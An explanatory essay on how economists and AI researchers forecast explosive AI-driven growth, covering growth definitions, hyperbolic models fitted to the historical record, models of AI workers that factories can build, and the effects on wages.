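# How to forecast very rapid AI-driven growth and the world that would follow it

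## What forecasts of explosive growth are about

World output has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. Some economists and AI researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) could raise that rate about tenfold, which they call explosive growth. The idea rests on a feedback loop. Today an economy can build more machines but not more people to run them, and the shortage of people holds growth back. If AI systems and robots could do the work, the economy could use its output to build more of them, and they would then produce more output. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), introduces the idea to general readers.

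In most published forecasts by economists, AI adds between a tenth of a percentage point and two or three points to yearly growth, far less than in forecasts of explosive growth.

### Capability, output and the world that results

A forecast in this field may be about how capable AI becomes, how much the economy produces, or what kind of world people end up living in, and these are easy to confuse. An intelligence explosion is very fast growth in AI capabilities, caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Explosive growth refers to economic output, and an industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical output as automated factories build more automated factories. Forecasts of the resulting world cover who owns the machines, what people live on, who holds power and whether people's lives are good.

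AI capabilities can improve much faster than economic output. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a commentary on the rival forecasts, AI reads medical scans more accurately than most radiologists do, but a hospital must deal with device regulation, malpractice liability, insurance codes and state boards before using it. Output can also grow faster than welfare. In a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, growth rises about tenfold and wages fall by about 85 per cent, according to Cunningham's summary in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). Davidson also warns that explosive growth would not necessarily be a good outcome.

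Most of the dramatic forecasts depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do every task a human can do, including physical tasks through robots. Some writers use the term for less capable AI, often AI that can do any job at a computer. The difference matters for output because an AI that can design a factory but not build one still has to wait for builders. Davidson's condition for explosive growth is slightly less demanding than full AGI. It requires AI that could replace people in most jobs, including cutting-edge research, starting businesses, and running and upgrading factories.

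### From Good's machine to growth models

The intelligence explosion is the oldest part of the subject. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

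Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. His prediction that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry has held up much better.

The argument has a gap, and much of the later literature is an attempt to fill it. Good's premises imply a better machine, and then perhaps a better one after that, but they don't establish how much better each will be or how long it will take to build, and whether there is an explosion depends on both. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, the successor manages a 5 per cent improvement, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. The improvements continue for ever, but no machine is more than about 21 per cent more capable than the first.

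Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, later recast the argument in those terms, as a question about the growth that comes from reinvesting intelligence in improving intelligence. Economists studied the growth of output. Robin Hanson added machine workers to a standard growth model in 2001, and its growth rate rose from 4.3 per cent a year to roughly the rate at which computers improve, which he took to be 40 per cent. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews this work from Hanson to Davidson; both authors were at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Groups that test AI systems have since studied the economics too. In July 2026 METR, which measures what AI agents can do, published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on whether AI's contribution to AI research could sustain its own acceleration.

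### Thirty per cent a year

The usual measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. Real GDP is GDP corrected for price changes, so it rises when people get more or better things but not when the same things cost more. Gross world product (GWP) is the same measure for the whole world. It also equals the number of people multiplied by their average income, because money spent on goods and services becomes somebody's income. World output can therefore double through a doubling of either population or average income.

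Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as growth in gross world product (GWP) of more than 30 per cent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu use a stricter definition, under which real GWP in a given year must exceed 130 per cent of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes years in which the world economy only recovers to an earlier level after a disaster. For example, if a war cut world output from 100 to 60 and output rose to 90 the next year, it would have grown by 50 per cent, but it would still be below its earlier peak and far short of the required 130.

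A single year of fast enough growth crosses the threshold, even if growth then stops. One of the arguments that Erdil and Besiroglu examine is about such a temporary surge, caused by rapid automation. The 30 per cent figure is a convention. An economy that grew by 18 per cent a year would not count as explosive, though it would be far outside the world's experience. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, used "20–30%" for the growth that "transformative AI", as she called it, would drive.

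Doubling times are easier to picture than growth rates. The time to double is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the yearly growth rate and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Output after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 years | 1.3 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 18% | 4.2 years | 5.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

The first row is close to ordinary experience; 2.5 per cent was also the median forecast for American growth by 2030 in a 2026 survey of economists and other groups. To illustrate the 30 per cent row, Davidson imagines past changes happening ten times as fast. Britain and the United States electrified their factories and homes between 1880 and 1950, which would have taken 7 years at the faster rate. Going from the first commercial mobile phone, which cost about $10,000 and gave half an hour of talk time,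 to billions of smartphones would have taken 4 years. Not every field would have to speed up equally. Fundamental physics could continue at today's pace if other areas sped up enough to make up the total.

### Growth that speeds up

Each row of the table describes exponential growth, in which the growth rate is constant and every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with the level, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

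The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out a simple case in 1985, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, retells. Suppose that AI does the research that makes computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes 2 years. The AI researchers now run on computers that are twice as fast, so they get through the same work in half the time, and the second doubling takes 1 year. The third takes half a year and the fourth a quarter. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never add up to more than 4 years, which is twice the first interval, and endless doublings fit inside it. A formula that gives these values is

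speed after t years = 4 / (4 − t),

with speed at the start equal to 1. It gives 2 after two years, 4 after three, 8 after three and a half, and no finite number at all after four. Mathematicians call that point a singularity.

The general version is an equation for how fast some quantity A grows: dA/dt = kAʳ, where k is a constant and the exponent r expresses how strongly the present level feeds back into growth. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. In Solomonoff's example r is 2, but in this equation any r above 1, even 1.01, sends A to infinity at a finite date. A small difference in one number thus separates two quite different futures, which is why so much of the technical argument is about measuring it. (Ord's own contribution is to show that the result also depends on how short each round of improvement can become.)

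Solomonoff's formula must stop describing anything real some time before the singularity, so the singularity should not be read as a prediction. In his example, computers are 1,024 times as fast after ten doublings, with a day and a half left before the singularity. After thirty doublings they are a billion times as fast, with about a tenth of a second left. No factory can produce a new generation of chips that quickly. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects growth to become infinite. He suggests treating the singularity as physicists treat singularities in their own models, as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before that date.

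The same is true of exponential growth, which usually turns out to be the lower part of an S-shaped curve. A formula can still be accurate for a while before it fails, and hyperbolic growth may cover an enormous range in a short time. If Solomonoff's formula held for three and a half years, computers would be 8 times as fast, and if it held for all but the last day and a half, they would be 1,024 times as fast. So the fact that such models imply infinite output is, by itself, only weak evidence against them. It matters more how much growth happens before they fail.

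### What output can buy

Output in the rich countries has not followed a curve like this for more than a century. Growth economists use two more terms to explain why it might.

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 per cent change in another. In one of the models that Erdil and Besiroglu use, the elasticity of output is 0.7 with respect to labour and 0.3 with respect to capital (machines, buildings, computers). One per cent more workers with the same capital therefore produce 0.7 per cent more output. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23 per cent, while doubling both capital and labour doubles it.

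An input to production is accumulable if more output can buy more of it. Capital is accumulable, but human labour no longer is. Davidson dates the change to about 1880, after which people in richer countries had fewer children as they grew wealthier. In Davidson's example, giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers who need them most would raise world output. A second billion would help somewhat less, and once ten billion were in use, another billion would make hardly any difference because no workers would be left to use them. If AI systems could use laptops as well as people do, this limit would disappear, because factories could produce both the laptops and their users. AGI would therefore make labour accumulable. Whether growth would then be fast and steady or keep accelerating depends on the elasticities.

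### How far apart the forecasts are

Cunningham lists fourteen forecasts of AI's effect on growth, published between March 2023 and September 2025. Only two of them have AI adding more than three percentage points to annual growth.

- Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, put the gain in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital together) at no more than 0.71 per cent over ten years, or about 0.07 points a year, in Cunningham's summary.
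- In Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, AI leaves GDP 1.5 per cent higher by 2035 and 3.7 per cent higher by 2075.
- Korinek and Suh's main AGI scenario, again as Cunningham reports it, has growth of about 18 per cent a year if AI can do all work within 20 years.
- GATE, a model from Epoch AI, gives growth of 30 per cent a year by 2035 on its default settings, according to the same compilation.

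Official forecasts are near the bottom of this range. The US Congressional Budget Office's February 2026 outlook projects that investment in AI and its use will raise annual productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points over the next decade, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*.

These numbers are less comparable than they look. AI Frontiers calls the difference between Acemoglu's 0.71 per cent and Korinek's 18 per cent 25-fold, but the first is a ten-year total and the second is an annual rate. On a yearly basis, the gap is more than two hundredfold. The Penn Wharton figures describe a higher level of output rather than lasting faster growth, since most of the gain has arrived by 2055 and the next twenty years add less than a percentage point. Korinek and Suh's 18 per cent depends on AGI arriving on a given schedule, while Acemoglu's figure rests on AI affecting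 4.6 per cent of tasks within ten years. Both calculations could be sound, because they start from different premises, and much of the disagreement is over which premise will come true. AI Frontiers traces the disagreement to which tasks AI will be able to do, how readily firms and regulators will let it do them, and whether it can take over research itself. The last of these probably matters most for explosive growth, because without it AI may raise output once and then leave the growth rate about where it was.

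A model's output can also differ from what its author believes. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, said he did not personally expect American growth to average 30 per cent over the next ten years, because he had longer timelines and doubts about the model. The people who have argued most carefully that explosive growth is possible give it only moderate odds. Davidson gave it at least a 10 per cent chance of happening this century. Erdil and Besiroglu thought the chances of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 were "about even", and cautioned against high confidence in that.

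## Starting from the historical growth record

Anyone forecasting growth for this century has to choose a past period to compare it with, and this choice of reference class can determine the forecast before any modelling starts. In the most comprehensive expert survey Davidson could find, the mean forecast was that world income per person would grow 2.1 per cent a year until 2100, and all the experts thought it 90 per cent likely that the average would stay below 5 per cent. The organisers had given them growth data for 1900 to 2000 and a warm-up question about recent American growth, but nothing about earlier centuries.

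The longer record shows growth accelerating. By Davidson's figures, world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year, and then only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30 per cent within decades. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, who prompted Davidson's investigation, charts the same data over two periods. The chart that starts in 1950 shows a straight line, while the one that starts in 5000 BC shows a line that ends up nearly vertical.

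### More people, more ideas

The best-known explanation of the acceleration is about population. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combines two assumptions. Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and any number of people can use an invention once it exists, so technology improves faster when there are more people. Meanwhile, people multiply until income per person is back at a fixed low level, so better technology leads to more people rather than richer ones. DeLong (2026), in *WEEK 2*, notes for a graduate course in economic history, describes life between 5000 BC and 1500 in much the same way. Together the assumptions give

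growth rate of population = [g / (1 − α)] × population,

where g is research productivity per person and α is the elasticity of output with respect to labour. Twice as many people grow twice as fast, which is hyperbolic growth.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. The growth rates below are averages worked out from his figures.

| Period | World population (millions) | Average growth per year |
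|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 to 5 | 0.004% |
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 to 50 | 0.06% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% |
| AD 1–1500 | 170 to 425 | 0.06% |
| 1500–1900 | 425 to 1,625 | 0.34% |
| 1900–1960 | 1,625 to 3,019 | 1.0% |
| 1960–1990 | 3,019 to 5,333 | 1.9% |

The theory fits very well when we compare the two ends of the table. The world had about 750 times as many people in 1960 as in 10,000 BC, and in the 1960s its population grew about 450 times as fast. The theory fits the middle of the table much less well. Between AD 1 and 1500 the world had several times as many people as between 5000 and 1000 BC, yet its population grew no faster. Kremer's notes mention the Mongol invasions and the Black Death, which may partly explain this.

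He also compared five regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age: Eurasia and Africa together, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. This test does not depend on the shape of a curve. If more people means more ideas, the regions that started with more people should have ended up with better technology. By 1500, the ranking by technology matched the ranking by initial population exactly. Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so chance alone would produce that match once in 120 times. But big regions differ from small ones in more than the number of inventors, and Davidson lists the search for rival explanations as work still to do.

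### A curve that reaches infinity in 2047

Forecasts made by extending hyperbolic curves have failed before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to 2,000 years of world population estimates, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, and the rate had halved by 2019.

David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, wanted to know what such a curve implies for output if one takes the statistics seriously. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts from the relation

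growth rate = s × (output)ᴮ,

and adds depreciation and a random shock at every moment. The number s is a constant, and B is the elasticity of the growth rate with respect to the level of output. B equals r − 1 in the notation of the earlier growth equation, so growth is hyperbolic if B is at all above zero. Using estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BC, Roodman puts B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent.

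The random shocks are Roodman's main technical contribution. Earlier researchers mostly fitted a smooth curve and treated each data point's distance from it as a separate error. In Roodman's model, a shock affects everything that comes later, so an epidemic could delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. The model therefore gives a probability distribution for output at each date. Its median date for infinite output is 2047. Davidson reports that its median for the first year of growth above 30 per cent is 2043, with an 80 per cent range from 2034 to 2065. In the model, the probability that output never explodes is about 10⁻⁶⁹, but that figure leaves out the chance that the equation is wrong.

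The date is weak because Roodman's curve implies faster growth in 2019 than actually occurred. Without the shocks and depreciation, the time left before the singularity is 1 / (B × current growth rate). In Solomonoff's example, B is 1 and computer speed initially grows by a quarter per year, which gives the four years found earlier. For Roodman's curve to reach infinity 28 years after 2019, the world economy would have had to be growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019, roughly twice its actual rate. Starting the same formula from 3.5 per cent, the average Davidson uses for the preceding 20 years, moves the singularity to about 2071. Davidson gives more weight to his own fuller model, which keeps the acceleration but starts from actual growth, and which delays explosive growth by about 40 years.

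Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either, since it would break the laws of physics. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest. The economy might grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if it used up something it depends on.

### Three jumps instead of one curve

The same history can also be modeled as a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. Hanson fitted two million years of world output this way in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, last revised December 2000).

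| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings of output during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150-fold | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140-fold | more than 9.2 so far |

Hanson then supposed that the next jump would resemble one of these. Dividing 6.3 years by each speed-up gives a doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. He calculated that if the new mode became noticeable in 2041, by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. In the abstract of the final version, he wrote more cautiously that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within the next century.

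The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next doubling time gives a false impression of precision. It rests on three speed-ups, and only two of them are transitions between economies. The first compares human output with the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. Hanson also fitted a version with four modes, and its average error was nearly the same (1.8 per cent against 1.7). That version gave a next doubling time of anywhere from two and a half weeks to four years.

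His dates are even less reliable. He projected the next transition from how much output grew during earlier modes, which gave 1976, 1996 or 2072, and the first two had already passed. The industrial mode has also not shown the growth rate he estimated for it. In the three-mode version, it takes over gradually and draws level with the old economy in 2020, when growth should have been halfway between the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.5 per cent a year. World output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7 per cent a year. Hanson ran one fair test, in which he refitted his models using only data up to 1900. Output grew 37-fold by 2000, compared with the 35-fold growth predicted by the four-mode version and the 22-fold growth predicted by the three-mode version, which he preferred.

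Researchers still dispute whether economic growth followed a single curve or came in a series of jumps. Ben Garfinkel argued against the single curve in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. His favourite alternative is that growth within each era was irregular, with a rough ceiling on its speed. In the discussion below the paper, Roodman replied that he was open to jumps. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700 only, output as high as that of 1820 had a p-value of about 0.1, so the industrial revolution was faster than the model predicted, but not by a wide margin. He put significant weight on the possibility that all the jumps are over. But he also pointed out that a forecaster who believes in jumps has no special reason to think they have ended, and that extending Hanson's sequence of ever faster growth modes would bring a singularity anyway.

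Better data might settle the matter but may never exist. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book of that name, found only two serious attempts to estimate long-run world output. One is Angus Maddison's, which draws heavily on a 1978 atlas of population by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for all dates before 1500. The other is DeLong (1998), which Hanson used. DeLong took Kremer's population series, itself based partly on the same atlas, and inferred income from population growth. The ancient output figures are therefore largely derived from population estimates, and Kremer's and Hanson's results do not independently confirm each other. Agreement between sources does not help much either. DeLong warned, in a copy of his paper on Equitable Growth's site, that estimates close to those of other authorities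 need not be correct. Hanson also called the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor" in a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*.

This problem doesn't undermine the general acceleration, because no plausible correction to the data would show population growing as fast in 5000 BC as in 1900. But the data can't establish whether growth sped up between about 5000 BC and 1500. Davidson concedes that if it did not, the evidence for a continuous feedback loop would be much weaker.

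### Why the acceleration stopped

Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, according to Roodman. Electric power, cars and computers all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate much. Forecasters who start from this record see AI as one more technology that keeps growth at its usual pace.

Davidson tries to explain both records with one mechanism. Doubling an economy's factories and workers doubles its output. If better technology also doubles how much each factory and worker can produce, output quadruples. Doubling all three inputs therefore more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns to scale. While higher output led to more of all three inputs, it fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Growth therefore accelerated, unless new ideas became harder to find at a very steep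 rate.

The fall in birth rates from about 1880, known as the demographic transition, broke that loop. Capital and technology could still accumulate, but together they were not enough to give increasing returns, and growth in the leading economies settled at a roughly constant rate. The timing fits reasonably well, since models in which output still feeds population overpredict growth in the leading economies since 1900 and in the world as a whole since 1960. On Davidson's account, the recent slowdown is therefore evidence against applying the old mechanism to a period when output no longer feeds population, but not against the mechanism itself.

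A rival explanation is that research became harder in the twentieth century. Davidson investigated this and was doubtful. In several growth models, output would have kept accelerating if it had still led to larger populations, even with research getting harder at the rate economists have measured. But this evidence comes from models, some of which include the mechanism in question, and he acknowledges that the cause remains uncertain.

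He compares three accounts of the future. The explosive account extends the record since 10,000 BC, using models in which both population and technology respond to output. The standard account extends the leading economies' record since about 1900 and predicts that output per person will grow roughly 2 per cent a year, or less as population growth slows. Someone who holds the ignorance account trusts neither set of models. Growth has risen greatly before for reasons nobody fully understands, so it would be odd to rule out another rise because of 120 steady years.

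For the near future, Davidson leans towards the standard account, whose data are newer and better. He thinks explosive models deserve trust only if AI comes to replace human workers, because extra output could then be used to increase the supply of labour again. He put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI this century at more than 30 per cent, and the chance that it would cause explosive growth at more than a third. Multiplying these gives the lower bound of 10 per cent that he is usually quoted for, but in an appendix he gives his actual estimate as about 30 per cent.

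If much faster growth were coming, some part of the economy should already be growing very fast. The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of this in American data on productivity, wages and capital. Five of his seven tests gave evidence against explosive growth, and naively extrapolating the other two put it at about 2100. These results made Davidson more doubtful of explosive growth before 2040 but hardly changed his view of the second half of the century. The data end in 2014, well before the current AI boom, so they are a weaker guide now than when Davidson wrote.

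### How long steady growth can last

Growth theorists have had trouble explaining steady growth, even though it looks like the cautious assumption. In most models meant to explain technology rather than assume it, growth stays constant only if some parameter has exactly the right value. In Roodman's equation, for example, B would have to be exactly zero. One possible explanation is that steady population growth produces steady growth in ideas, but American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, as Roodman notes, while growth in output per person barely changed.

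Growth may have been less steady than it appears. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity across many countries and periods has risen by constant amounts, not constant percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 1 a year, its growth rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent by the time it reaches 200, after 100 years. At a constant 1 per cent, it would have reached about 270 by then. But the size of the yearly gain has also changed. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) dates increases to around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so this history also contains occasional jumps, the latest in the middle of the supposedly steady period.

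Falling population could end growth altogether. Women in rich countries now have fewer than two children on average, and Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what happens if world population eventually shrinks instead of levelling off. In standard models, living standards stop rising while the population dwindles towards zero. Kremer's assumption about ideas shows why. If today's population improves technology by 1 per cent a year and then shrinks by 1 per cent a year for ever, all future years of human life add up to only 100 years of today's population. That raises technology to about 2.7 times its present level and no higher. The link between people and ideas that makes growth explode when output feeds population therefore also makes growth die out when population falls.

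Karnofsky argues from physical limits, without a theory of ideas, that steady growth cannot continue forever. At 2 per cent a year, the economy would double about every 35 years and be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time even at the speed of light, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Energy use would reach a limit much sooner. If it kept growing on Earth as it has, waste heat would boil the surface water in a little over 400 years, according to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*.

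Some readers objected that value need not come from material, since people can keep inventing better uses for the same atoms. Karnofsky responded in a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. The objection has some force, because GDP measures value, not weight. Horii's *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* presents a model in which a constant flow of new goods produces stable measured growth, with no exponential rise in quantity, quality or variety. But in that case, steady measured growth of 2 per cent would not mean that the economy was expanding in the way Karnofsky's calculation assumes. Karnofsky thinks new discoveries and resources are much more likely to run out first.

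He concludes that the world should prepare for stagnation, explosion or collapse. The calculation shows that present growth can't last for ever, but it gives no reason to expect the change this century rather than in the next or much later. Growth of two per cent a year until 2100 would multiply output by a little over four, far below any limit set by the number of atoms. The case for a break this century needs a possible cause, and Davidson's candidate is a workforce that factories can build.

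## Modelling an economy whose workers can be manufactured

Economists describe what an economy can produce with a formula called a production function. A standard version is

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3),

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponents are the elasticities of output with respect to capital and labour. In a competitive economy they also give the division of income: two-thirds goes to workers, which economists call the labour share, and one-third to the owners of capital.

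If the number of workers stays the same, doubling capital doubles the cost of replacing worn-out machines but raises output by only 26 per cent (2^(1/3) = 1.26). Eventually all saving goes to replacing machines, and output can then rise only if technology improves.

Now suppose that firms can buy workers as they buy machines, in the form of AI systems and robots. Doubling both then doubles output, and the economy can save twice as much for the next round. Its growth rate settles at

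s × B − δ,

where s is the share of output saved, B is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines and AI workers, and δ is the share of them that wears out each year. Nothing in this formula shrinks as the economy gets bigger, so growth can continue without better technology. If technology does improve, B rises and growth accelerates.

### How cheap an AI worker has to be

Whether such growth is fast depends mostly on B, and therefore on what an AI worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how low the price must be, holding technology constant and using exponents of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for capital. In their model, growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if an AI system that does one person's work costs less than

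$150,000 × s^(10/7).

At a saving rate of 20 per cent, which is ordinary for Western countries and low for East Asia, the limit is about $15,000.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that AI hardware able to do one worker's job would cost about $15,000. They assume that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²² a year, and that a dollar's worth of AI hardware performs about 2 × 10¹⁸ a year. Dividing the first annual figure by the second gives the price, if AI software uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does. Growth in their model comes from the gap between this price and what a worker produces. The United States has about 165 million workers and an output of about $30 trillion, so one extra worker adds about $127,000 a year in the model. The first AI systems to cost $15,000 and do the same work would therefore pay for themselves in about six weeks. When Erdil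 and Besiroglu let investment take several years to produce results, growth fell only slightly.

The growth forecast depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power, which determines the price of an AI worker. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, growth is proportional to the saving rate and to that price raised to the power −0.7. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for the brain. At the same hardware prices, an AI worker would then cost between $150,000 and $15 million. Even at $150,000, an economy saving 20 per cent would grow by only about 6 per cent a year, before allowing for depreciation. But hardware keeps getting cheaper, which Erdil and Besiroglu deliberately ignore, and an AI system might need much less computing than a brain to do the same job.

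Their argument from increasing returns doesn't depend on this price. It adds research to the model, so that output can buy better technology as well as machines and workers. Suppose output rises by 1 per cent and the economy spends the gain in the usual proportions. It then has 1 per cent more machines and AI workers, which together raise output by 1 per cent. It also does 1 per cent more research, which eventually improves technology by about 0.32 per cent, a figure Erdil and Besiroglu take from a well-known study of American research productivity. The initial 1 per cent rise therefore leads to a further rise of 1.32 per cent. Growth accelerates whenever this further rise is more than 1 per cent. With human workers, it is about 0.65 per cent, because the extra machines contribute only a third of a per cent.

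The result has some room for error, since the total would still be just above 1 even if doubling all the machines and AI workers raised output by only 62 per cent. The result relies more heavily on the theory that growth comes from the number of people (or AI systems) having ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu find that this theory explains several facts reasonably well, including why no leading economy has sustained growth much above the fastest rates of population growth, about 3 per cent a year. They acknowledge that some economists attribute growth to institutions instead. If those economists are right, adding researchers might achieve less.

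Their remaining argument, for a temporary surge in growth, depends on how quickly automation happens. If replacing human labour eventually made the economy five times as large, the change would add about 5.5 per cent a year if spread over 30 years, or 38 per cent if completed in five.

### A hundred million extra workers

Cunningham's draft essay *Taking AGI Literally* makes the same point with a simple example. He assumes 100 million AI systems, each able to do anything a person can, whose number doubles every year. He gets the starting number from chip sales. By 2030 the world will probably have AI chips equivalent to about 100 million Nvidia H100s, and he counts each as one worker.

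If they all join the American workforce of 165 million and capital stays the same, output rises by 37 per cent. The table shows what happens next. In the last column, the economy has $70 trillion of capital and $30 trillion of output before the AI systems arrive. Each year it invests 20 per cent of its output and loses 5 per cent of its capital to wear.

| Year | AI workers (millions) | All workers (millions) | Output growth, capital fixed | Output growth, capital accumulating |
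|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 365 | 24% | 27% |
| 2 | 400 | 565 | 34% | 38% |
| 3 | 800 | 965 | 43% | 49% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,765 | 50% | 58% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 3,365 | 54% | 66% |
| 10 | 102,400 | 102,565 | 59% | 92% |

Growth starts slowly because doubling the AI workers doesn't yet double the whole workforce. Once people are a negligible part of it, labour doubles each year and output grows by a factor of 2^(2/3), or 1.59. Cunningham's draft gives a rise of one-third a year, which doesn't follow from a labour exponent of two-thirds. He is right that output would come close to doubling every year once capital accumulates too, but this would take longer than his "pretty soon" suggests. In this calculation, output is nine times its original level after five years, but annual growth is still below 100 per cent in the tenth year.

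In the example, the number of AI workers doubles every year, whatever they cost. At Erdil and Besiroglu's price of $15,000 each, the 1.6 billion AI workers added in the fifth year would cost $24 trillion, about a seventh of the previous year's output, so the economy could afford them. At $150,000 each, they would cost more than the previous year's entire output.

Counting one chip as one worker is another strong assumption. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, which matches Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for the brain. On the estimates Restrepo cites, however, 100 million chips would amount to between 100,000 and 10 million workers. If the number of chips kept doubling each year, overestimating how many workers each chip equals would only delay the process, by about three years for a tenfold error and ten years for a thousandfold one. But if firms have to pay for the chips out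 of what AI workers produce, the same error makes each chip less profitable than assumed, and the number of chips would double more slowly.

### Automating production and automating research

So far AI has been taking over both the production of goods and the research that improves technology. Trammell and Korinek (2023) consider the two separately in their review of the theoretical literature, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*.

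For production, they focus on how easily machines can take over from people. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of machines to workers when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Today it is no higher than 1, so a shortage of workers holds back output however many machines there are. Above 1, machines can drive growth on their own. In the extreme case, where a machine can do anything a worker can,

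Y = A × K + B × L,

and B now stands for the productivity of people. Trammell and Korinek give A a simple interpretation, as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is 1 and all the machines build more machines, their number doubles every year. If A then rises to 2, it triples. Growth is therefore exponential when A is constant and faster than exponential when A improves. People might respond to their growing wealth by saving less, but under standard assumptions about saving, this would not stop the acceleration.

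If AI automated only research, people would still do all the other work, and their number would still limit output. Trammell and Korinek conclude that growth might speed up if many AI researchers could work usefully in parallel, but it might not. Their main result is therefore that automating production is enough for very fast growth, but automating research alone may not be. Forecasts often emphasise research because AI may automate it sooner. Trammell and Korinek define AGI as AI that does every cognitive task. Such an AI could do much of research without doing the physical work that their production result requires.

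The model also includes land, meaning any natural resource in fixed supply. Natural resources now receive less than 5 per cent of income. If land's exponent is 0.05 and machines do all the work, the long-run growth rate is the rate of technological progress divided by that exponent. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year, the economy then grows by 20 per cent a year. The same formula gives 1.5 per cent if capital's share is a third and the workforce is constant. Land stops growth from accelerating without limit in this model, but growth can still be more than ten times as fast.

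This could happen even if robots never got cheaper. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, a robot always costs the same amount of output, and firms build none as long as people are cheaper. But wages rise with technology, so robots eventually become worth building. If a robot initially cost ten times as much as the worker it replaced and wages grew by 2 per cent a year, firms would start building them after about 116 years. They conclude that full automation will probably come eventually if it is possible at any price, though their argument doesn't show that it will come soon.

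### What would happen to wages

In all these models the labour share falls towards zero, but wages need not fall. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots to immigration. If the newcomers had exactly the same skills as everyone else, wages would return to their old level once the economy had built enough capital for the larger workforce. If the newcomers had different skills, people could specialise in what they were relatively good at, and their average pay would rise.

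Wages can still fall if robots draw investment away from the equipment that people use. Suppose some capital is robots that work without people, and the rest is tools for human workers. When robots become more productive, investors move money into them, and each person has fewer tools to work with. If capital's exponent in the production function is one-third, wages rise only if technology for human workers improves more than half as fast as robots do. If robots improved by 10 per cent a year, that technology would have to improve by more than 5 per cent a year for wages to rise.

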